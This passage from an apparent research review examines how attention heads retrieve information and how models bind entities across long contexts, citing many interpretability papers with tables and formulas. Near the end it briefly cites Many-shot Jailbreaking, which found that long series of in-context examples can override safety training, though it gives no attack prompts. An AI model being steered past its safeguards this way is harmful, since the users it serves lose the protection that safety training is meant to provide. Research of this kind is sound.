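Even the retrieval heads vary greatly in how widely they spread their attention. Zhou and colleagues studied three such heads in Qwen3-Coder and counted how many tokens accounted for 90% of each head's attention.

| Retrieval head | 32K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 43, head 31 | 55 | 21 | 42 |
| Layer 2, head 19 | 4,540 | 10,468 | 9,858 |
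| Layer 24, head 25 | 13,836 | 24,621 | 39,614 |

At 64,000 tokens, one head places a given share of its attention on 21 tokens, while another spreads the same share over 24,621. The concentrated head shows no sign of dilution as the context becomes four times longer. The most diffuse head spreads that share over nearly three times as many tokens, although they make up a smaller part of the context, about 30% instead of 42%. Averaging these heads would hide that one barely changes.

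The number of tokens that receive most of the attention also depends on the task. In another example from the same paper, the word "Galápagos" in a long passage led a retrieval head to spread 90% of its attention over about 8,000 tokens, many of them on related subjects. When the task was to find one planted fact, two tokens received 96.6% of the attention.

The diffuse heads may be doing something useful with the many tokens they attend to. Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of limiting what retrieval heads could read. One let each head keep as many tokens as it needed to cover an estimated 90% of its attention, and the other kept 4,096 tokens for every head. At 64,000 tokens, on a task that required finding one item among similar ones, the model scored 98.6 with the flexible limit and 50.7 with the fixed limit, while the original model scored 99.7. Both versions chose tokens with the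 same kind of selector, so some heads probably needed more than 4,096 tokens.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how stable these differences are. Zhou and colleagues report that retrieval scores stay highly consistent across documents. But Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, found that a head's attention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could be almost perfectly concentrated for one input and variable for another. I think these findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two papers measure different things.

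A retrieval score shows whether a head attends from a repeated passage to its earlier copy. Xu and colleagues used a coarse approximation of the attention weights to measure how widely attention spreads, but a head can concentrate on a sink without retrieving anything. Neither result settles whether the same heads retrieve at every length.

### What happens to behaviour

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) is the best-known evidence that models use long contexts unevenly. Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was usually highest when it came first or last and lower when it was in the middle. The number of tokens and competing documents stayed the same, so neither can explain the difference. Simple dilution can't either, because its formula has no term for position.

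*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Kenneth Li et al., 2024) found that models followed their system prompts less closely within eight rounds of dialogue, and that attention to the system prompt also fell. Dilution should reduce this attention somewhat as any conversation grows. But the dialogue also added content that could pull the model away from its instructions, so the two declines might have different causes.

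The models in both studies are old, and newer ones do much better at simple retrieval. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the unmodified Qwen3-Coder found a planted fact 99.9% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 100% at 64,000. It scored 99.7 at both lengths when it had to find one item among similar ones, but its score for listing the most common words in a text fell from 81.8 to 65.3. RULER lengthens that last task by adding more uncommon words, so the number of competing items rises with the number of tokens, and keeping the instruction fixed was not enough to isolate the effect of length.

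The drop from 81.8 to 65.3 could have several causes inside the model, which can't be told apart from the score alone. The heads that collect repeated words might have lost attention to the extra words. Those heads might also have worked as before while later layers failed to distinguish similar counts.

Measuring the attention weights would help, but a low weight doesn't prove that a head has failed. If a name mover gave "Mary" a weight of only 0.03 in a long context, and the contributions from thousands of filler tokens mostly cancelled out, "Mary" could still be the strongest candidate in its output. Backup heads could also make up for a weakened name mover. The circuit can also fail when a name mover attends as sharply as ever, but to the wrong name, because the S-inhibition heads before it no longer mark the repeated one.

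## Do the same attention heads retrieve information at every length?

The heads that read from far back in a context of a few thousand tokens are largely the same ones that do so at 100,000 tokens. However, the heads that supply an answer change from one generated token to the next, so a circuit defined as a list of heads can contain the right heads without identifying which of them matter for a given token.

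### How researchers identified these heads

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave models a random sequence of tokens repeated once. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the earlier copy of the next token and raised the model's score for that token. Because the tokens were random, the head couldn't rely on which words usually go together. In small models made only of attention layers, knocking out these heads greatly reduced how much the model gained from earlier context, but the evidence for large models was correlational. The contexts were also short by current standards, as the main measure compared the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th.

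Induction heads identified on repeated random tokens seem to behave similarly in more natural text. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) identified them this way in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then ran the model on transcripts of several language models talking to each other. The heads attended more to the continuations that had dominated the conversation than to comparable control positions. This comparison only measures where the heads attend, so it doesn't by itself show that the conversation depended on them.

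Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy from much further back. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question about it. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token comes from the needle and the head's highest attention weight is on that same token in the needle. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set that the head copied, then

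retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 context lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and 10 positions in the text. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

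In the version published in 2025, Wu and colleagues report that masking (switching off) the top 20 retrieval heads in a Llama 2 model left it with an accuracy of 63.6 on the needle test, compared with 94.7 after masking 20 random heads. With 50 retrieval heads masked, all three models they tested scored below 50. On questions about recent news articles, masking 100 retrieval heads in a Mistral model lowered its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, from 55.7 to 32.3, while masking 100 random heads barely changed it.

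The type of error depended on how many heads were missing. When only the strongest heads were missing, a model often returned part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. When more were missing, it tended to make up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

These results show that a small set of heads does much of the copying, but not that the same heads do it at every length, because the score averages over lengths. A head that retrieved reliably at 2,000 tokens and never at 50,000 could still score well above 0.1. The score also counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a passage. Some later studies instead measure how much attention goes from the question to the evidence, so two papers on "retrieval heads" may study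 somewhat different heads.

### Evidence that heads keep their range

Training a model for longer contexts changes its retrieval heads little. Wu and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B, which has a 4,000-token window, with a version trained further for 80,000 tokens, and found a correlation of 0.84 between the two models' head retrieval scores. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that 24 of the top 30 heads stayed in the top 30 over the first 20 billion tokens of this training. Between later checkpoints, the overlap stayed above 93%. In the small models of *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), every retrieval head detected before long-context training remained one afterwards, and a few new ones were detected.

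These studies compare a model before and after training, so they don't test whether one finished model uses the same heads on short and long prompts. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Autonomy-of-Heads*. They measured how far back each head in Qwen2.5-7B attends on average, at context lengths from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. The pattern across layers and heads stayed largely the same, but they present it as heatmaps, which could hide small changes.

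Yang and colleagues also argue that a head's weights partly determine its range. Multiplying the matrix that produces a head's keys by the one that produces its queries gives a single matrix, which determines what content in a query matches what content in a key. A standard decomposition splits this matrix into separate matching directions, each with a strength. If p₁, p₂, … are those strengths after scaling them to add up to 1, then

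effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Effective rank roughly counts the directions that matter. It is close to 1 if one direction dominates and equals r if r directions are equally strong. In Qwen2.5-7B, heads with a low effective rank generally attended further back. Effective rank is computed from the weights, which don't depend on the prompt, so it ranks the heads in the same order at every length.

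Yang and colleagues tested whether this ranking identifies the heads that retrieve by hiding a passkey in a 32,000-token context and giving it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then restricted more and more heads to attending to only the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. Accuracy collapsed quickly when they started with the heads of lowest effective rank but hardly changed when they started with the highest, and a random order gave results in between. Long-range retrieval in this model therefore depends on heads that researchers can identify without running any prompts. But the test used one length and a different model from the heatmaps, so it doesn't show that the same heads are needed at 4,000 tokens and at 100,000.

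Average distance is also a coarse measure of what a head does. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the context has about the same average distance as one that attends only to a name in the middle. If a head stopped retrieving the name and spread its attention evenly as the context grew, its place on the heatmap might not change.

### Evidence that the active heads change

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test to each generated token separately. Their needle was a random identifier, so the model had to copy it from the context. At each token, they counted a head as active if it attended most to the needle token the model was about to produce.

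| Model | Active heads per token | Heads active at least once | Overlap between consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.51 |

The overlap is the number of heads active at both tokens divided by the number active at either, so in every model a large share of the active heads changed from one token to the next. The measure may exaggerate this change somewhat because it counts each head as either active or inactive. If a head splits its attention almost equally between the right token and an attention sink, a tiny shift can switch it from active to inactive.

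Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with a fixed list of those that retrieve most often on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was 0.35 with the top 20 heads and only 0.12 with the top 100. I think the top 100 include nearly all the active heads, although Lin and colleagues take the drop as evidence that even a longer list misses most of them. With 13 active heads and 100 on the list, the overlap cannot exceed about 0.13 even if every active head is listed, so a value of 0.12 means that about 12 of the 13 were. The active heads do change, but nearly all of them seem to come from the same tenth of the model's heads.

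Retrieval still depends heavily on which of those heads are active at a given token. Lin and colleagues ran the model once to find the active heads for the next token, masked them, and generated the token again. In Llama-3.1-8B, this damaged retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list. In another test, as they masked more active heads, others became active, including several from the top 20, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 were masked. The result was similar on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages.

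The clearest evidence that the heads retrieving information change with length comes from Li, Wang and colleagues' *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026). They tested six models that read both text and images. For each head, they measured the attention from the question to the evidence, then subtracted the attention the evidence received when "N/A" replaced the question. They selected the top 5% of heads by this score at each of five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

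Of the heads selected at 128,000 tokens, 71% were also selected at 8,000 when the evidence was text, and 60% when it was an image inside a larger image. In the largest Qwen model, the image heads selected only at 8,000 tokens were in layer 33 on average, and those selected only at 128,000 were in layer 52. Li and colleagues suggest that longer contexts may require more processing before the model can find the right image. But the longer inputs also contained more distracting passages and images, which might explain the change as much as length does. A fixed cutoff can also exaggerate small changes, since a head can drop out of the top 5% with almost the same score as before.

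In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the heads selected at 8,000 tokens reduced accuracy on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more to 9.1% for text and zero for images. Masking those selected at 128,000 tokens reduced accuracy on short inputs to zero for both. Li and colleagues conclude that heads found at one length can remain important at others. That is probably true of the heads selected at both lengths, but the test provides little evidence about the rest. If this model is typical of the six, about 41 of its 58 selected text heads were in both sets, and masking those alone might explain the entire drop in accuracy. Masking only the heads selected at a single length would show whether they matter at other lengths.

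### Can a stable head have a changing role?

The heatmaps and the token-by-token results are compatible, because a head can keep the same average range while its use varies from token to token. In *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) observed both in Llama 3 8B. They called a head local at a given token if at least 60% of its attention was on the first 16 tokens and the latest 112. Some heads were local at more than 95% of tokens, others were local at less than half, and a third group switched between local and distant text depending on the query.

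They then found that they could restrict up to 60% of the heads to the local window without harming performance on long-context tasks if the choice of heads was fixed, and up to 90% if they chose again for every token. This suggests that some heads need distant text only at certain tokens. A heatmap of average distance would show such a head as medium-range at every length, while a token-by-token test would show it switching between local and distant text.

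Zhou and colleagues report that a single long text was enough to sort the heads of two Qwen3 models into retrieval heads and local heads. The same explanation fits this result, because their scores also average over many tokens.

The change that Li and colleagues found is harder to reconcile with the heatmaps, because they averaged each head set over 120 tests at one length, which should mostly cancel out token-by-token switching. The most likely explanation is that most heads keep their general range but their ranking changes, so some contribute more to retrieval at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000. The definition in *AdaRoPE* (2026) can hide this possibility, because it describes a retrieval head as one whose output remains stable as long as the context contains the target. That excludes any head that fails at long range, so an experiment using this definition can't test whether retrieval heads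 are stable.

### What a fixed list of heads leaves out

A circuit found on short prompts probably includes most of the heads that do the same job in a long context, but those heads may not be enough on their own. Suppose the circuit includes 71% of the heads that retrieve at 128,000 tokens. A faithfulness test that replaces all activations outside the circuit with their averages would remove the contribution of the other 29%, and the circuit might fail even though every head in it still retrieves. A low score would then show that the circuit is incomplete at that length, not that its heads have stopped working.

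Another problem is that the indirect object circuit explains only one token, "Mary", while an agent copying a file path has to produce many. The results of Lin and colleagues suggest that the agent will use different heads for different parts of the path, so a list based on the first token may omit heads used for the tenth.

A better description would include the conditions under which each head is active. This may be feasible, because the switching isn't random. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict which heads were active from the model's final hidden state, and it did so with F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86 across the five models. (Here F1 combines the share of predicted heads that were active with the share of active heads that it predicted.)

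Even a precise list of heads doesn't establish what each one contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found a head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that seemed to matter for adding times. Removing it along with four others damaged the answers, and restoring its activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. But when Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the addition answer's score rose less than it did with a control activation from another subtraction prompt. The head apparently passed on something broader than "add". Ablating a head deep in an agent's context would likewise leave its contribution unclear.

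Many causal tests of retrieval heads also use prompts much shorter than an agent's context. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) did most of its patching at 4,096 tokens, although the models support 128,000. In a single run at 8,192 tokens, retrieval depended slightly more on the slowly rotating parts of the position encoding than at 4,096.

Fixed lists of heads can still be useful in agents. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) gave agents records of earlier task attempts, which improved their performance. Masking the 10 heads with the highest retrieval scores in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, or the top 5 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removed much of that improvement. Masking the same number of random heads had little effect. These heads seem to help an agent use its own history, at least when that history is in the prompt.

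### Using retrieval heads to redirect attention

If retrieval heads still identify the right text when the model fails, their attention could help the rest of the model. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea, starting with a task in which the model follows a path through a list of connections. At each step, it must find the one connection that leads on from its current location. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from nearly perfect in short contexts to about 20% at 32,000 tokens. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5%, but the total attention on it fell sharply, as attention dilution would predict.

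The constant 5% makes the ranking look more stable than it is. Ye and colleagues lengthened the context by adding connections, so the top 5% also grew to include more of them. In a list of 100 connections, the right one would have to be among the first 5, but in a list of 1,000 it could be 50th. The extra connections were also competing items, so the fall in accuracy isn't due to length alone.

DySCO uses a fixed set of retrieval heads but chooses which tokens to emphasize anew at every step. Before the model generates a token, the method runs part of the model and averages these heads' attention, giving some weight to the previous step's average. It selects the tokens that together receive 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to a maximum of 8,192. It then adds log β, where β is greater than 1, to those tokens' scores in every attention head, which multiplies their weights by β relative to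 those of the other tokens. The method requires no training and adds about 4% to 6% more computation when the model writes 8,000 tokens after reading 128,000.

Qwen3-8B needs YaRN to read contexts of 128,000 tokens. At that length, DySCO improved on the model with YaRN by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, and by 3.5 points on a test that requires finding one conversation among many similar ones.

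The choice of heads accounted for much of the benefit, but not all of it. On LongBench v2 at 64,000 tokens, the score rose from 43.4 to 51.2 with retrieval heads and to 47.0 with random heads. On the path task at 16,000 tokens, it rose from 19 to 33 with retrieval heads and to 20 with random heads. Choosing the tokens once at the start and boosting them throughout gave only 23, so a fixed list of heads was useful on this task mainly because the heads attended to different tokens at each step. Ye and colleagues identified the heads once, on a set of search-engine questions called Natural Questions, and used them on every task.

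The gains support the view that retrieval heads often locate the right text when the model fails to use it, since the method changes only the attention weights. But stronger attention was not always enough. On the path task at 32,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 21% to 33%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 1% to 2%. The method boosts every selected token equally, so it can make the right connection stand out from unselected text, but not from a wrong connection that the same heads selected.

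## What happened when a circuit for linking names to facts was tested on longer inputs?

Binding is a model's ability to keep track of which items belong together, such as a person and the food that person likes. An agent needs it to remember which file contains which function, or which test produced which error. Researchers found that on lists of two or three pairs, models retrieve the answer by its place in the list. On lists of 20 pairs, this explanation works well only near the two ends. In the middle, models rely heavily on two other mechanisms. The number of pairs explains most of this change, while very large amounts of filler text have a different effect.

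### The account from short lists

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that a model gives each entity and its attribute the same internal tag, called a binding ID. To answer a question about the entity, the model retrieves the attribute with the matching tag. Later studies found that the tags record order, so one tag means "first" and another "second".

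*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in more detail. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. As the model processes the story, it tags each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. It copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they work like an address. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the same tags to the last token of the prompt, where they work like a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's tag, "second". The model then uses that tag to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

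To test this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the researchers wrote a second story that reversed the order of the characters and changed the drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They then patched the last token's activations from the second story into the first. The model should say "tea" if those activations contained the answer itself, and "beer", the first drink in the original story, if they contained only the answer's position. "Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions. The model said "beer" when they patched any layer from 34 to 52, and "tea" when they patched layers after 56, so it apparently works out the answer's position first and looks up the word in later layers.

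The same steps explained how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handled stories with three characters. Preliminary evidence suggested that Llama-3-70B-Instruct also used them on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. But the directions that encoded the tags differed significantly between the two sets of stories. An algorithm can therefore carry over to new text even when the directions a researcher found for it do not.

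Llama-7B seems to track an object's place in a list by counting items, mostly ignoring other words. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), the model read which object was in each of seven boxes and then completed a sentence about one box. The researchers found a circuit of 72 heads, some of which carry the object's place in the list. Patching those heads from another prompt should have made the model name the object at the same place as the other prompt's answer. The model did so 35% of the time when the other prompt began with some irrelevant text, but only 25% when it began with an extra object and box, and 20% when it mentioned three extra boxes before the answer. Guessing among seven objects would give 14%, so the effect was modest even at best.

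### One patch, three possible answers

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked whether retrieval by place still explains the answer when the list is longer. They compared it with two alternatives, using pairs of prompts like these:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Counterfactual:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

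The right answers are "tea" and "pie". The researchers ran the model on both prompts and replaced the residual stream at the last token of the original with the one from the counterfactual. They did this just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer, when the residual stream should contain only the information the model will use to find that answer. Each mechanism would produce a different result.

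| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | Answer to the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The answer is in the pair with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The answer is the token "pie" | pie |

If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

The lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains the name in the question. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which uses the same three categories, calls it perhaps the most intuitive. The need for the reflexive mechanism, which uses a pointer from the answer token back to that same token, is less obvious.

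A model might need such a pointer because tokens cannot attend to later tokens. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" The answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the list, so the activations at "Tim" cannot contain information about tea, and a search for "tea" could not find a match there. But the model can store a pointer to "Tim" at the later "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it to "Tim".

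The patch might have copied over the answer itself and not a pointer to it, because "pie" is also the right answer to the counterfactual prompt. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed Ann's food in the counterfactual to "cod", which does not appear in the original prompt. If the patched activations already contained the answer, the model should have answered "cod", but it did not. It did answer "cod" when they patched one layer later, after retrieval had begun. The model could therefore name a food that was missing from its prompt, so the earlier patch must have carried a pointer whose target was not there.

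### What happened with 20 groups

Most of the experiments used lists of 20 groups, usually with three items each, as in "John put the medicine in the office". Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, on two of their ten tasks. They ran all ten on two of the models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

In Gemma-2-2B, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last group. When the patch pointed to the middle of the list, only about 20% of the answers came from exactly that position, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained many of the others. Of these two, the reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, as in "Who put the medicine in the office?", and the lexical mechanism was stronger when it came last. The same general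 pattern held in the other models, and also when the researchers chose the wording of each group at random from 12 versions.

The 20% figure understates the strength of the positional mechanism. Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups close to the one the patch pointed to. The model still located the group approximately, but it confused the eighth group with the seventh or ninth. Similarly, probes on the activations could easily tell the first and last groups apart, but the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list.

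The model can still answer correctly when its positional signal is imprecise. The patch makes the three mechanisms point to different items, but in an ordinary prompt they all point to the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism point to the same item as the stronger of the other two, the model consistently answered with that item. The lexical or reflexive signal can pick out the right item from the few that the positional signal indicates.

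### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each candidate answer a score. For the candidate in group i, the score is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, so groups near that place also get some of the score. Its width, σ, depends on the place:

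σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups and α, β and γ are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. This lets the curve be narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. In the other two terms, the expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, so each mechanism adds to the score of a single group. Their weights, w_lex and w_ref, can differ from place to place, while w_pos is the same everywhere.

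If the patch points to group 6 by position, group 10 by name and group 14 by the reflexive pointer, the first term boosts groups 5 and 7 nearly as much as group 6. The second term sharply boosts group 10 and the third sharply boosts group 14, but neither boosts the groups next to them.

To fit the formula, the researchers made 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three places and averaged the model's output probabilities within each combination. They fitted the weights on 70% of these averages and split the rest between validation and testing. The scores below, for Gemma-2-2B on a task about musicians, measure how similar the predicted and actual probabilities were, where 1 means identical. The scores are averaged over questions about the first, second and third item in a group.

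| Account of the model's answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with position as one exact place | 0.85 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position only, as one exact place | 0.44 |

The last row is the account from short lists, which does worse than a uniform guess. This is partly because it gives all the probability to one group, so it misses completely even when the model chooses the next group along. Replacing the exact position with a bell curve raises the score from 0.44 to 0.76. The earlier account was therefore right that models use position, but wrong about how precisely they can do so in a longer list.

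The combined formula did about as well on a second task and in Qwen2.5-7B, with scores between 0.92 and 0.95. But these scores describe averages over many patched prompts and cover only the candidates in the list, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula also has a separate lexical and reflexive weight for each of the 20 places, so it can't predict results for 50 groups without being refitted.

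### More groups or more tokens?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every list size from 3 to 20 groups and found that the positional mechanism became steadily less reliable for the middle groups as the number of groups increased. Lists with more groups also have more tokens, so the decline could have been an effect of length. To test this, they added filler to the shorter lists until all of them were as long as the list of 20. The padded lists behaved much like the unpadded lists with the same number of groups, which suggests that length did not cause the decline.

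Over this range, the number of competing items therefore matters much more than the number of tokens. But a list of 20 short statements is probably no more than a few hundred tokens long, so the control is weak evidence about contexts of 10,000 tokens or more.

### Ten thousand tokens of filler

In a separate experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested much longer inputs. The task was to say which object was in which box. They wrote 1,000 filler sentences that contain nothing to keep track of, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted them between the groups. They increased the filler to as much as 500 tokens between groups, or about 10,000 tokens in all.

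The mixture of mechanisms stayed about the same even when the prompt was ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence, while the positional mechanism and the answers close to its target gained slightly. The positional signal also became less precise for groups early in the list. With 10,000 tokens of filler, it carried almost no usable information about position in the first half of the list, except for the very first group, and more in the second half.

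The positional mechanism gained influence even as it became less precise. This is possible because the experiment measures each mechanism's contribution relative to the others. If the lexical signal fades, position can determine more of the answers despite being a worse guide than before.

The experiment doesn't show why the lexical signal fades. Attention dilution and distance are both possible causes. Because the filler was between the groups, adding more also moved the early groups further from the question. Placing all the filler before the list would increase the total length without changing that distance, and placing it after the list would move every group away from the question by the same amount.

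The model's limits might also be responsible. Google designed Gemma 2 for contexts of up to 8,192 tokens, and half of its layers attend only to the most recent 4,096. In the longest prompts, those layers could not attend directly from the question to any group in the first half of the list, which is roughly where the information about place disappeared. This wouldn't explain why the first group was an exception, but a model with a longer window might behave quite differently at 10,000 tokens.

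Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a weaker lexical signal and a noisier positional one might explain why models get "lost in the middle" of long inputs. This is plausible, but the filler test only measures which mechanism determines the model's answer when the two favor different answers. Supporting the explanation would require showing that the model also makes more mistakes on ordinary, unpatched prompts when both signals are weak.

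### Other models and other tasks

A model may still be able to recall a pair after information about it fades from the activations. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used texts that gave two entities different colours, and tried to read the colours from the activations at one entity's token. The right entity's colours were only slightly easier to read than the other's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. According to the paper, the model doesn't store the pair permanently but retrieves it from the original text when needed. A probe deep in a long context could therefore find nothing even though the model would still answer a question about the pair correctly.

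Training can change which mechanism a model uses. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the patching test from "Mixing Mechanisms" to text prompts with up to eight objects. Models trained only on text relied on position, while models also trained on images mainly matched the content itself, which is close to the lexical mechanism. The two kinds of model might respond differently to a longer list, because only the positional mechanism weakens in the middle of the list.

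Some tasks that seem to require binding may hardly use it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) fitted a similar mixture of binding, recency and stereotype to models' choices of pronoun. The mixture matched the models' behaviour with similarities of 0.915 to 0.995, but binding contributed little, and removing it sometimes improved the match. A high score for a mixture is therefore not evidence that every part of it matters. Similarly, an agent might appear to remember which status belongs to which file when it is only repeating the latest status it read.

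It is uncertain how much of this applies to the most capable models. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that the models it examined represent the current and previous entities in largely separate sets of directions, but can use information about the previous one only in limited ways. Newer frontier models succeed at a task that exposes this limit, which suggests that they may have better ways of binding. Some mechanistic tests also still use very short lists. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests binding IDs with just two pairs, so its lists lack the middle positions where the positional mechanism could fail.

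The texts in "Mixing Mechanisms" are also much tidier than an agent's context. They follow templates, each item occurs in only one group, and the filler mentions nothing that could be confused with the answer. The published filler results cover only one model, with 2 billion parameters, on one task. An agent may read the same file name forty times, with a different status after each edit. A lexical search for that name would find forty matches, and only the latest would give the file's current status. To choose it, the model would need to know the order of the edits, and that kind of information became blurred in longer lists. The blurring was worst in the middle, so the model might easily find the latest edit but not the state of the file twenty edits earlier.

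## Do many examples in the context change the mechanism or only strengthen it?

An agent that has edited the same file forty times has forty examples in its context of how it writes an edit. Language models readily continue patterns from examples in their context (in-context learning), so a long transcript can push a model towards repeating what it has done, including its mistakes. A circuit found on a prompt with five examples could explain this repetition if more examples only strengthen the same mechanism, but it would be a poor guide if the model switches to another mechanism after a few hundred. The evidence so far mostly suggests that more examples strengthen the same mechanism, even where behaviour changes suddenly, but it comes from tidy prompts rather than agents' transcripts.

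### Agents that imitate themselves

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found signs of imitation in eight environments, including mazes, web tasks and strategy games. When a model wrote the fifth token of a reply, for example, it attended disproportionately to tokens around the fifth position of its earlier replies. As the context grew, attention to earlier replies rose steadily, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

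Deleting history raised Qwen3-8B's average score across the environments from 54.4 with the full history to 64.9 with only the latest 6 rounds. It scored 68.9 when the software let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to the latest one. Adding a summary of the deleted rounds barely changed that score (68.8). Deletion did not always help, since GPT-4o-mini did best with its full history in two of the eight environments. These scores also don't show how much of the harm comes from imitation, because deletion removes tokens and distracting observations too.

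*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied how a model's own errors in the context affect its later steps. Gemma 3 12B sustained a long task for more steps when its context held only the most recent turns, and so fewer of its mistakes. Removing older turns was workable because each step depended only on the current state. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same study found that past errors cause further errors whatever the model's size, but that the effect disappears when the model reasons at length before answering. Agents that reason this way may therefore imitate their past mistakes much less.

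### How the effect grows

Anil and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that a long series of examples can override a model's safety training. They also found that the effect of examples grows roughly as a power law. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the law as

L(n) ≈ L(∞) + A/n^α

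where L(n) is the model's prediction error on the nth example, L(∞) is the error that no number of examples would remove, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.5, the removable part of the error is ten times smaller at the hundredth example than at the first.

A single smooth curve is weak evidence for a single mechanism. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derived a different formula by treating the model as a learner that updates its beliefs about which task it faces. On GPT-2 models, this formula was as accurate as existing ones. If formulas with different assumptions fit equally well, we can't infer from the fit what happens inside the model.

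### One mechanism that grows stronger

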